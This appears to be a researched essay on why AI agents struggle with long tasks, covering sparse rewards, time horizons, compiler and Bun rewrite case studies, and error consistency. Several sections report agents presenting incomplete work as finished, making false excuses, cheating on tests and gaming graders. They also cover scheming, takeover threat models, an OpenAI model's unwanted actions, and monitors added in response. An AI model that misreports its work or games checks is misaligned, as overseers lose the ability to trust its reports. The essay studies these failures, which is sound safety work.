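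Human time best indicates how far an agent must generalise when the person and the agent lack the same knowledge. Neither the contractors nor the models had seen METR's private code before, which may be why the contractors' times came closer to the models' results. Long jobs inside a company often depend on knowledge that new employees and agents both lack. New employees can take weeks to become productive, and Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because an agent that can do a month's work might be able to pick up context as a new employee does. An agent that took over the payment records would have to learn the same unwritten rules as a newly hired engineer. The engineer's three weeks would include the time she needed to learn them, but an agent could find that part much easier because it reads a thousand pages in minutes, or much harder because it seldom asks colleagues.

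## Sparse feedback in training and during the task

An agent moving a company's payment records can lack feedback both in training and during the task. In training, it may get a single reward after three weeks' worth of work, which gives the training algorithm little to learn from. During the task, it may have no way to tell whether the records it has already moved are right. Either problem can occur without the other. A developer who knows the answer to a puzzle can automatically reward the agent for solving it, even though the agent gets no hint before it submits. An agent may also be able to run tests on a kind of program it never saw in training.

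### One reward for many actions

In the usual setup, each token the model writes counts as an action. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the reward as 0 for every action before the end, then 1 if the finished text contains a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. This creates a credit assignment problem, because the reward doesn't indicate which of the earlier actions led to the result.

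A common method is to compare several attempts at the same task. *MIRL* (2026), a paper on training models that work with images and text, gives the formula for an attempt's score:

A = (r − μ) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

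Every action in an attempt receives the same score, so a success that included a useless hour-long detour reinforces the detour too. Over many attempts this should average out, because detours also occur in failures, while useful actions occur mostly in successes. But a longer attempt has more actions sharing one score, so the algorithm needs more attempts to distinguish useful actions from detours.

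If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the group teaches the model nothing. The success rate p also limits how much a single result can reveal:

information in bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A result that the developer could have predicted carries much less.

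| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Chance that eight attempts teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 bits | 43% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits | 92% |

### A hundred short tasks or one long one

A developer can give an agent 100 one-hour tasks or one 100-hour task. If each task ends in a single pass or fail, the short tasks provide at most 100 bits of feedback and the long one at most 1. The agent does about the same amount of work in both cases if it writes roughly as much per hour of human time.

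The actual ratio depends on how good the agent already is. METR's original curve predicts that GPT-5 would pass 66% of one-hour tasks and about 4% of hundred-hour tasks. The short tasks would then provide up to 92 bits and the long one about 0.26, a ratio of roughly 350.

Short tasks lose most of their advantage once an agent has nearly mastered them, though they still provide more information per hour. If an agent passes 99% of one-hour tasks, each task provides only 0.08 bits, and a hundred provide 8 bits. If its risk of failure per hour stays constant, the agent passes 37% of hundred-hour tasks, and a single hundred-hour task provides up to 0.95 bits. The hundred short tasks therefore provide about eight and a half times as much information as the long one.

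### How much the shortage of information matters

Ord extended this reasoning to whole training programmes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that each token in pretraining provides up to 16 bits of information at first and about 3 bits for most of the process. Reinforcement learning on maths problems provides at most one bit for every 10,000 tokens or more. For software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million output tokens, so each token provides less than a millionth of a bit. Longer tasks provide even less information per token, because the number of tokens grows while the reward remains a single pass or fail.

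These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord acknowledges that some information is more useful than the rest. Whether an agent completed its task is nearly always relevant, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever is. He also has to explain why reinforcement learning has clearly worked.

Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became far better than people at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He expects language models to lose breadth too as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. If he is right, an agent that practises 40-hour programming tasks may improve very little at 40-hour accounting tasks, and differences between kinds of task would matter more than they did when most progress came from pretraining.

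*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, replies that counting bits ignores what the bits are about. Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates to a model, which would be very surprising if only the amount of information mattered. The essay's explanation is that most of the information in pretraining, such as which word comes next in some sentence, has little to do with the task, whereas the reward concerns only success.

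The best evidence for this reply comes from comparing reinforcement learning with imitation. A developer can collect a model's own successful attempts and train it to predict every token in them, which provides far more information per attempt than one reward. According to the essay, this works less well than reinforcement learning, the opposite of what one would expect from simply counting bits.

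But the essay agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning doesn't generalise far. According to the essay, it works when a model needs only a small change to succeed, and it could never teach a model language from scratch. A few hundred long episodes might therefore be enough to teach an agent to check its figures before it submits them, but they would be far too few to teach it bookkeeping.

### Remedies for sparse rewards

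Mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, can prepare a model for long tasks. The developer trains the model to predict text that resembles its later work, such as records of agents using software tools. Every token provides information, as in pretraining, and the aim is to make the model good enough that some of its attempts succeed. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, this stage becomes more important as tasks get harder. It reduces how far the agent must generalise to a long task, even before the agent has been rewarded for completing one.

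Partial rewards provide more information from each episode. If a long task has ten checkpoints and the algorithm learns the result of each, an episode can provide up to ten bits. If it learns only how many the agent passed, the limit is about 3.5 bits, because there are eleven possible totals. Separate results also help with credit assignment, since a failure at the sixth checkpoint after five passes narrows down where the agent went wrong. The intermediate goals in Kim and colleagues' Sudoku experiments worked this way. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a score, however precise.

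But checkpoints have to measure real progress. In the payment move, a program can easily check that the old and new systems contain the same number of records. An agent rewarded for passing this check may learn to make the record counts match while half the dates are wrong.

Developers of older game-playing systems often dealt with late rewards by training a value function, which estimates partway through an episode how well it is likely to end. A move that raises the estimate can then earn credit immediately. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that value functions perform poorly in language models and that comparing whole attempts works better. So a well-tested method for long games has not carried over to long office tasks.

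Curricula, which *h1* found very efficient in theory, can keep an agent's success rate closer to 50%, where each result is most informative. Each result on the longest tasks still provides at most one bit, but by the end of a curriculum the agent passes often enough for its results to come close to that limit.

These methods supply a reward only where a program can recognise good work. For other tasks, developers can train a second model as a grader, but the agent may learn to produce whatever scores well, even if the work is poor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a possible example in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He found that on large tasks that are hard to check, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the difficult parts and presented the work as finished. He suspects that the way such tasks were graded in training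 rewarded this.

Greenblatt was describing his own experience and could not see how Anthropic had trained the models. But he also used AI reviewers, and their ratings are more direct evidence of how well one model can grade another. The ratings were sometimes surprisingly weakly related to how much an agent had achieved, partly because runs in which agents cheated looked better than honest runs. A learned grader with this fault would provide plenty of information per episode, but much of it would be wrong.

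### Checking work during the task

Kwa and colleagues read through their agents' attempts and found that every model often had trouble telling whether its solution was correct unless it had clear feedback or an easy check, such as a set of tests. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", required the agent to guess a hidden function. The agent could try inputs and see the outputs, but it had reason to limit how many it tried.

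For example, an agent might try the inputs 1 and 2 and get back 2 and 4. The function could be 2x, but x² − x + 2 gives the same two results. The two functions differ at 3, where the first gives 6 and the second 8. An agent that submits 2x without a third probe can't know whether it is right, and one that keeps probing until it is certain may use up its budget.

Two tasks are weak evidence, and a limit on probes makes a task hard in ways other than withholding feedback. The finding also covers only models released up to early 2025. More recent evidence comes mostly from long tasks on which agents can check their work as often as they like.

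Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) claims that agents perform best on software engineering tasks that need few new ideas and can be verified easily and with few resources. He estimated that, as of March 2026, the best public models had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on such tasks. This is about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought a factor of more than 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks, so a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks.

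He attributes the difference to a loop in which the agent writes a set of tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and runs them again. The agent may misjudge a problem or break something, but the next run usually reveals the mistake. Most errors in this kind of work therefore only delay the agent, and few are fatal, which keeps the hazard low. The loop is also why he thinks horizons on these tasks are growing faster than exponentially, because an agent that notices and repairs all its errors could work for any length of time.

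The loop helps much less when a task needs a clever idea, because an agent can't reach one by fixing failed tests one at a time. In Greenblatt's own trials, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, though the code was of low quality. On a research task that was also easy to check but already had a very good solution, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

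These were informal trials on tasks that Greenblatt doesn't identify, and the human times are his estimates. He had also spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to measure. He puts the 90% horizon on such tasks far below the 50% horizon, and predicted that the 90% horizon would be closer to hours or days than to months by the end of 2026.

### Two long jobs with automatic checks

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a public example from February 2026. Carlini, who works at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, without internet access. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the copies produced about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites and could build a working version of Linux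 on three types of processor.

At first, the agents progressed quickly because the suites contained hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failing one. They got stuck compiling the Linux kernel. This was a single pass-or-fail test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC too. The agents could now fix different bugs in different files, and eventually their compiler handled the whole kernel without GCC, except for one start-up stage.

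On one type of processor, that start-up stage still relied on GCC because the agents' version of the code was too large. The compiler also produced slow programs, and towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' environment. He warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an even larger job. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Sumner, its creator, estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it in Rust. Using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, he did it in 11 days. Bun's existing test suite, with a million separate checks, was written in a third language, so the same tests applied to both versions.

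Besides using tests, Sumner had two further copies of the model review each piece of code and look for reasons why it was wrong. They caught bugs in plausible-looking code that the Rust compiler had accepted. He also watched the work for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong, so the agents did not complete the job unaided. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner, like Carlini, has an interest in the result.

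### When length and feedback disagree

These examples make it possible to compare task length with feedback as a predictor of success:

| Task | Prediction from length | Prediction from feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A half-hour programming exercise with tests | Success | Success |
| A new C compiler with large test suites | Failure | Success |
| A half-hour search for a hidden function with costly probes | Success | Failure |
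| A three-week payment move with no tests | Failure | Failure |

The two predictors give the same answer for the exercise, and they also do so for the payment move, so neither case can show which predictor is better. Ordinary comparisons of short and long tasks are made up mostly of such cases.

The compiler is more informative. Nobody timed a person writing it, but Greenblatt counts it among tasks that would take people months to years. For a task of 2,000 hours, roughly one working year, METR's formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 1% chance of success. The agents didn't finish everything, but they got much further than that figure suggests. The hidden functions support the same conclusion with the opposite result, since the models did worse on them than on other tasks of similar length.

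Something else could explain both cases, though. Programmers have written many C compilers, and the code and textbooks on the subject are public, so the agents were following a familiar design. The Bun rewrite had the original code to copy from, and the agents that rebuilt gotree in MirrorCode could run the original program. Long tasks with precise checks tend to involve copying something that already exists, because the original supplies the check. People are also more likely to publish accounts of projects that worked.

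Good tests also turn one long job into many short ones. An agent that picks a failing test, fixes the fault and runs the suite again needs to know little about the other 100,000 lines. The whole compiler may take a person a year, but each repair may take an hour and look much like a training task. On this view, the agents never faced a year-long task as METR defines one, with parts that depend on each other. We would then expect trouble once the parts did begin to depend on each other, and at the end each new feature broke an old one.

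The payment move has no close counterpart among these examples, but agents can do some work of this kind. Greenblatt got them to complete parts of small, relatively straightforward safety research projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. The main obstacle was the agents' poor judgement, and he often made up for it by having them work more thoroughly than the task required.

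### Unfamiliar or hard

If agents fail without feedback only because they seldom trained without it, they are failing to generalise far enough from their training, and more training without it should remove the failures. Such training will help much less if missing feedback makes a task hard for anyone.

The hidden functions show that both can be true of the same task. A developer who chose the function can grade every guess automatically, so an agent could practise on thousands of such puzzles. It might learn which probes are most revealing and when to stop. But if 1,024 functions are equally likely and each probe gives a yes or a no, eight probes can produce only 256 different sets of answers, so even a perfect agent would find the right function at most a quarter of the time, however much it practised.

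Greenblatt's account offers some evidence on whether sparse feedback matters more in training or during the task. He argues that when a task is easy to check, developers can train on it and the agent can test its own work. He has the impression that agents do much worse on tasks where they can't check their own work, even if developers can still grade it, and that the further drop is much smaller when developers can't easily grade it either. If he's right, much of the difficulty would remain even with plenty of training. But he doesn't put numbers on these differences, and tasks that agents can't check may be harder for other reasons.

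Carlini's project comes closer to an experiment because the model, and therefore its training, stayed the same when he introduced the new kernel test. Only the feedback changed, from one result for the whole kernel to results for small groups of files, and the agents, which had been stuck, began to make progress. Some of that gain came because the new test let 16 agents work on different bugs, which a single agent would not have needed.

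An agent can sometimes create its own feedback, and training probably has a large effect on whether it does. An engineer moving payment records between systems with no tests to run might recalculate last month's totals in both systems, or move ten customers' records first and ask the accounts department to check them. A leading model has the knowledge to do either check. But if an agent's training tasks nearly always came with tests, it had little need to learn to create its own.

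An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving agents the same programming tasks with the tests either visible or hidden, and grading all the agents with the same tests at the end. The difference in success would measure how much checking during the task helps. The experimenter could then train one group of agents on thousands of tasks with hidden tests and repeat the comparison, which would show how much of that difference came from lack of practice.

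## Whether trained behaviour carries over to longer tasks

An agent that spends three weeks moving payment records to a new system can fail in two ways. It may lack the competence and get half the dates wrong. Or it may move every record correctly but delete the old system without permission, or leave a known fault out of its final report. These are failures of conduct, because the agent could do the job but didn't do it as its developer and user intended.

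A time horizon measures only whether an agent completes tasks, so it can't show whether the agent behaved badly along the way. Two agents that each complete half of all 16-hour tasks have the same horizon, even if one asks before it deletes anything and the other doesn't. When METR catches cheating and counts it as failure, the horizon falls just as it would if the agent lacked skill.

Some behaviour also cannot be observed until an agent is competent enough. An agent that gives up on the payment move after an hour never gets far enough to delete the old system. One writer compares this to judging how a model develops characters over a whole novel when it can only write a paragraph.

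### Policies that fit the same training

Suppose a developer trains an agent on one-hour tasks and checks each one thoroughly. The agent could learn any of several policies, or rules for choosing what to do, and earn full reward with each:

| What the agent learned to do | One-hour task, thorough check | Three-week task, brief check |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the user's instructions | Correct work | Correct work, with known faults reported |
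| Do what the user will rate highly | Correct work | Work that looks good, with some faults hidden |
| Make the measured figures come out right | Correct work | Matching record counts, whatever the records contain |

Richard Ngo and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated which of these policies an agent would learn. They did so in the comments on Ngo's essay about the risks of narrow AI systems, when GPT-3 was still their example of a large language model. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what people want. Ngo expected developers to teach good reasoning on tasks with short feedback loops and then transfer it to tasks with long ones. He saw little reason for a system that understood the world well to favour easily measured goals on the long tasks.

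Christiano agreed that competence could well transfer. An agent that had learned to group seconds into minutes, hours into days and days into weeks could plausibly go on to months and years. It could also gather money and influence, which are useful for almost any goal with a distant deadline. Training over longer and longer periods would remove ways of reasoning that fail over long ones. But an agent rewarded for lowering reported crime might then become good at doing so over ten years, for example by discouraging victims from going to the police.

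Ngo replied that a longer version of a task is often a different task. The actions that lower reported crime over 100 minutes have very little in common with those that lower it over a decade. An agent with ten minutes to add to a user's knowledge would tell her things, but one with a year might do original research. A motive tied to one kind of task would therefore give the agent little guidance on the long version. He instead expected a general motive to follow instructions to carry over, which developers can train on a very wide range of tasks.

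Christiano objected that doing what the user will rate highly is an equally general motive. It may also earn more reward in training, because the agent is rewarded whenever it can fool the person rating it. Ngo thought agents would be bad at fooling people for most of their training and might not have a concept of reward at first, whereas they would deal with human instructions all the time. Christiano answered that models were already starting to respond to quirks in how people rated them.

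They also disagreed about whether people would notice the wrong policy in time. Ngo pointed out that people can put far more effort into judging a deployed system than into judging each training example, and can watch it for years. An agent that never trained on these later judgements would have had little chance to learn to game them. Christiano thought the gap between training and later judgements would be smaller, and that developers could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans to train on. He also thought that going from one-month tasks to two-year tasks was a short step. It adds fewer than five doublings of length to the roughly 21 covered by training on everything from one second to one month.

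An agent is more likely to manage a longer task if it is only slightly longer than the tasks it trained on, but this doesn't show which policy the agent learned. Christiano noted that an agent with the wrong motive could also look good over long periods, so people couldn't easily test for the right one. He thought the outcome was an open empirical question and put the chance of a good result, if people really try, between 25% and 75%. Both sides of the disagreement expected a good deal of competence to carry over, so the increase in agents' time horizons since then doesn't settle it.

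### An agent trained on year-long tasks

If length were the only problem, a developer could solve it by training at full length. A critic raised a similar idea in 2025 while discussing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. The critic accepted that nobody can predict how an AI will behave in conditions vastly unlike its training, but asked why an AI trained to follow instructions on one-year research tasks would not follow them on similar one-year tasks.

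The length ratio here is close to 1. Under the critic's plan, such agents would do the research needed to align a slightly more capable successor, which would then do the same for the next one, so no system would have to generalise far beyond its training.

One commenter replied that an agent people can trust with a year of research is more like a solution to the problem than a starting point, since Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. A reviewer can at least check whether the agent changed the tests on those tasks, but it is much harder to tell whether a year of safety research makes the next model more obedient or helps it evade oversight.

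The subject matter can also change. The same commenter imagined an AI that had trained on overseeing chatbots to stop them offending users, and then had to oversee models that design medicines to stop them harming patients. Each new successor would also be more capable than the models its overseer had trained on.

Small risks would add up over the generations too. The commenter supposed a 98% chance that alignment survives each step, which gives it about an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and a 50% chance of surviving 34. This is Ord's constant hazard applied to generations instead of hours. The critic expected the risk to stay manageable because each generation would also put more work into checking the next.

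The critic thought the answer depended mostly on whether early agents of roughly human ability would scheme, behaving well under close evaluation and differently when they thought they weren't being watched closely. The length ratio can't measure this difference, because a year-long task is the same length whether or not it is closely supervised. Another commenter argued that an agent able to do a year of valuable research would probably be able to reason about anything, including why it was doing the research. Training on other year-long tasks wouldn't necessarily show what it would conclude.

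### Whether agents need long-term goals

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah argues that the length of training episodes limits which bad goals an agent is likely to learn. He agrees that developers could easily reward deception by accident. But if no episode lasts longer than a month, he expects the agent to learn to seek a high score within that month. Taking over the world would serve a far more ambitious goal, probably with a much longer horizon. Shah thinks short-term deception could still generalise to long-term goals, and he works on preventing this, but doesn't consider it the default outcome.

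His argument is more reassuring about takeover than about ordinary misconduct. Suppose an agent trained on week-long episodes gets a year-long job with a review every Friday. If it aims only at a good review, it has 52 chances to make its work look better than it is, and it needs no long-term goal to do so.

The argument also weakens as training episodes get longer. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, describes a path to takeover in which developers reward results over increasingly long periods and models learn to pursue apparent success over those periods. Christiano made the related point to Ngo that useful work over even moderately long periods involves preparing for the future and gaining influence, so it may resemble work over much longer periods in the ways that matter.

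Developers could avoid some of this risk by not giving agents long-term goals. Joe Carlsmith argues in his report *Scheming AIs* that much of the research needed to make AI safe doesn't require such goals. Agents can look for bugs in a program, run short experiments, test a system's security, or write papers that people and other AI systems review within a fairly short time.

He extends the argument to projects that people couldn't plan themselves. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, and doesn't know how. She asks an AI for the next step, rewards it if the step is good, carries the step out and asks again. The AI optimises only for the immediate reward. If she can recognise good steps, its best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars.

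When an agent works on a project one step at a time and a person approves each step, the project can be much longer than anything the agent trained on while each task stays within the trained length. If the agent trained on day-long tasks and each step is a day's work, a year's project is about 250 tasks, each with a length ratio of 1. The person holds the long-term aim and has to notice when a step is bad. If the agent can persuade the person to approve bad steps, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, which is a less dangerous failure than plans for a takeover.

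Carlsmith lists several reasons to remain pessimistic. Some of the necessary work may be too hard for people to check. Developers may be unable to keep an AI's goals short-term, and someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term planner. Training agents directly on long-term goals may also work better. He thinks people may well train them this way anyway, because companies want results such as the highest possible profit in a year's time.

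### Agents' conduct on large projects

Greenblatt found skipped work on large jobs, and he also found it when he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project, which included reproducing a published result, and told it to be thorough. When an AI reviewer pointed out such gaps, the model would make excuses, such as being short of time when there was no time limit.

Yet when Greenblatt asked the model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. The model could evidently tell that the work was incomplete, so incompetence can't fully explain why it had presented the work as finished. Greenblatt suspects a mixture of habits, which is close to the policy of doing what the user will rate highly. He doubts that the model was sabotaging him or pursuing a hidden plan.

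Whether the models stopped early seemed to depend on the length of the run. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it would have filled its context window of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6, which has a window of 1 million tokens, tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalised long runs, or failed any run that overflowed the window. An agent trained that way could learn to stop as its context fills, even when work remains.

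But these jobs were also difficult, unusual and hard to check, so it is unclear how much their length contributed to the problems. Greenblatt says the way he uses AI probably makes the problems more common, and he expects people who work closely with a model on typical programming tasks to see far fewer. He also found that models barely seemed to try on conceptual writing that is very hard to check, and such writing can be short.

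He sees more misconduct when he pushes models near the limits of their ability, and guesses that this will remain true. If he's right, a task's length relative to the agent's time horizon (t/h) may predict misconduct better than its length relative to training (t/L). He gives about a 70% chance that the problems will be greatly reduced within a year, even on tasks that are as hard for the models of that time as today's tasks are for current models. He thinks similar problems are very likely to persist on work where human experts often disagree.

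### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is about a model OpenAI designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained a new model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. A user might tell an agent on Monday never to touch the live database, and by Thursday hundreds of pages of other text may have followed that instruction. If the agent then changes the database because it has forgotten the rule, its misconduct comes from a lack of competence. Better memory would fix that, but it wouldn't stop an agent from hiding faults to get a higher rating.

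Longer runs would also produce more misconduct if the agent's behaviour didn't change at all, because they give it more opportunities. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of an unauthorised action in each hour of task length:

| Task length | Chance of at least one unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% |
| 40 hours | 3.9% |
| 1,000 hours | 63% |

To show that an agent behaves worse as it moves beyond its training, evaluators would have to find that it misbehaves more often per hour late in a long task than early on, in otherwise similar situations. OpenAI recommends evaluation runs as long as those in real use, which would help measure these rates, but it gives no figures of its own.

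Alongside the training, OpenAI added evaluations based on the failures, gave users more control, and introduced a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. These results are better evidence that the safeguards work as a whole than that good conduct now carries over to longer tasks.

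### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent with the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way every time, while one that loses its way should fail differently from run to run. To find out which happens as models work for longer, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

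Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time. In this example, two agents attempt a programming task with two tests, and each fails half of the tests on average:

| Agent's results over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
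|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes one test, always fails the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test in half of its runs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models. In most experiments, they ran each question at least 30 times. The tasks included difficult science questions, SWE-bench Verified, and questions about how a model would behave, such as whether it would accept changes to its training. When they sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting.

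This comparison mixes length with difficulty, because models reason for longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared each model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length. With 30 attempts, each half had about 15. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence on both the science questions and the programming tasks, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

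*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A long argument may be able to make several answers to a question plausible when a short one could support only one. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering it.

The researchers also didn't choose how long each attempt would be, so confusion may have caused the longer reasoning. When Hägele and colleagues controlled length by giving models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget helps models to go back and correct mistakes. Their result makes it doubtful that longer reasoning itself makes errors inconsistent.

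Their most controlled experiment used small networks trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Error-incoherence rose as the networks took more steps, even though the tests ran for 2,048 steps, half the length of the runs in the training data. The networks had learned each step separately from correct examples, so they had not been trained to recover from their own mistakes. Errors can therefore become less consistent over a long run even when it is no longer than the runs in the training data.

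Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, they believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing for the tasks they used. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. The conduct Greenblatt describes may be an example, if he is right that training rewarded it.

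Most of the tasks also tested competence. The questions about a model's behaviour come closer to testing conduct, but they ask what the model would do instead of observing it during a long job. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt at an open-ended version of the question about being disconnected, so its answers are a poor guide to how it would act. This doesn't show that its actions would vary as much.

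In the comments on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the researchers conceded that parts of their blog post had overstated the results' implications for AI safety, and they revised it. They maintained that the link between task length and inconsistent errors is extremely robust. They also acknowledged that the name "coherence" was confusing, because they had measured only whether errors are consistent between attempts, not within one attempt.

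That distinction matters for long tasks. Suppose an agent does the payment move ten times, makes a different mistake each time, and spends the rest of each run carefully hiding it. The runs could differ enough to give a high error-incoherence, even though the agent consistently deceived its user for days in every run.
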